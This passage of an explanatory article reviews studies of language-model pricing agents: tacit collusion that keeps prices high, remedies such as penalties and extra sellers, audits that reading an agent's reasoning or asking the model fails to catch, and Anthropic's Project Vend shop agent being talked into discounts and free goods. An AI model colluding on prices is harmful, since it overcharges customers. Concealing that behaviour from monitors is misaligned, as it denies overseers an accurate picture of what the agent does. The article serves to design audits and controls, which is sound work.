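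| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning helped under the first prompt, but most runs still ended above the competitive price. Under the second prompt, the number of such runs rose from two to four, which could easily be due to chance.

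The penalty worked better. Each round, the software subtracted an amount from the seller's profit:

penalty = chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The agents observed only their reduced profits, not the formula. A real regulator would find this scheme hard to copy. It would need to know the competitive price to calculate the overcharge, and fines usually arrive years after the conduct, when the agent that set the price may no longer exist. A marketplace could charge a fee every day, but it would also have to estimate the competitive price.

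The third seller drew its prices at random from around the old competitive level, and both agents cut theirs. But Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that adding a third seller can have the opposite effect. Their agents used the model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
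| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on the rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

The third seller in this experiment was another patient language model, so unlike Garra's random seller, it could join in keeping prices high. Adding a competitor therefore helps most when it behaves differently from the others. Using a different model may not be enough, since the larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as identical ones, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead.

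Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data sharing and encouraging sellers to use different algorithms. Restricting data has a drawback, however, because a seller who can't see rivals' prices can't match a discount.

### Audits and the objections to them

The most direct audit compares prices with the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues favour measuring outcomes because high prices harm customers regardless of the model's reasoning. An auditor can calculate the competitive price exactly in a simulation, but in a real shop has to estimate costs and demand, and an honest seller with high costs can look like a colluding one.

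A second kind of audit tests whether agents punish a rival for cutting its price. The auditor copies the agents into a test market, forces one to cut its price and watches how the others respond. A simpler version uses past prices to measure how closely each seller follows its rival. In Fish and colleagues' data, a $1 change in the rival's price was associated with a change of about 10 cents in the seller's own price in the next round under the high-price prompt and 2 cents under the other. Garra found the reverse, at about 8 cents and 17 cents. A screen based on this measure would have given Garra's lower-priced sellers the worse score. Competitive sellers also match a rival's price cuts.

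Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show mathematically in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can rise close to the monopoly level even when each seller pursues its own profit and no seller's strategy contains a threat of punishment. An agent could therefore pass a test for punishment and still help produce such prices.

Reading the agent's reasoning takes less work but is not reliable enough alone. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models and found that honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive pricing. The model whose reasoning best matched how it actually set prices still charged more than the competitive level. Asking the model beforehand is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

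Some researchers propose testing agents before sellers can use them. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, propose in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that regulators run language models in simulated markets to find the conditions that lead to collusion. Their own trial used two models in English and Portuguese, and the language affected the outcome. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that reasoning agents should be certified before they make market decisions.

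Certifying one agent is difficult because collusion depends on its rivals. The same patient agent produced prices 22% above the competitive level against a copy of itself and as little as 2% above against a Q-learning program. A certificate would also cover only one prompt, and a single sentence in the prompt can change the result. Testing each agent against several likely rivals, including a copy of itself, would be more useful. A seller can do this without a regulator, but it can't test its competitors' actual agents, so the authority or marketplace would still have to monitor real prices.

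### Project Vend

An agent running a real shop had the opposite problem and set prices too low. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent chose the stock, talked to customers over Slack and changed prices at the checkout.

The agent lost money, partly because it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. An employee questioned why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent then announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

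The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports on newer models and added controls. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and its prompt required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedure among the most useful changes. However, the effect of any one control is uncertain, because Anthropic also changed the models and tools, and staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

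A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less successful. It prohibited sales at margins below 50% and required all financial decisions to go through it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

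The 50% rule was an instruction from one model to another, and the checkout did not enforce it. Enforcing a minimum list price in code would not have been enough, because discounts and refunds could still have reduced the margin. An item that costs $15 must sell for $30 to earn a 50% margin. A 25% discount lowers the payment to $22.50 and the margin to 33%, and if the seller gives a full refund without a return, it loses the full $15. The minimum should therefore apply to what the customer pays after discounts, and refunds and credits should have a separate limit that only a person can raise.

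Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the shop, and they also found ways to get free goods. Tests with cooperative customers would have missed this, so before a seller lets an agent negotiate prices, it should test the agent with people who are trying to get goods for free.
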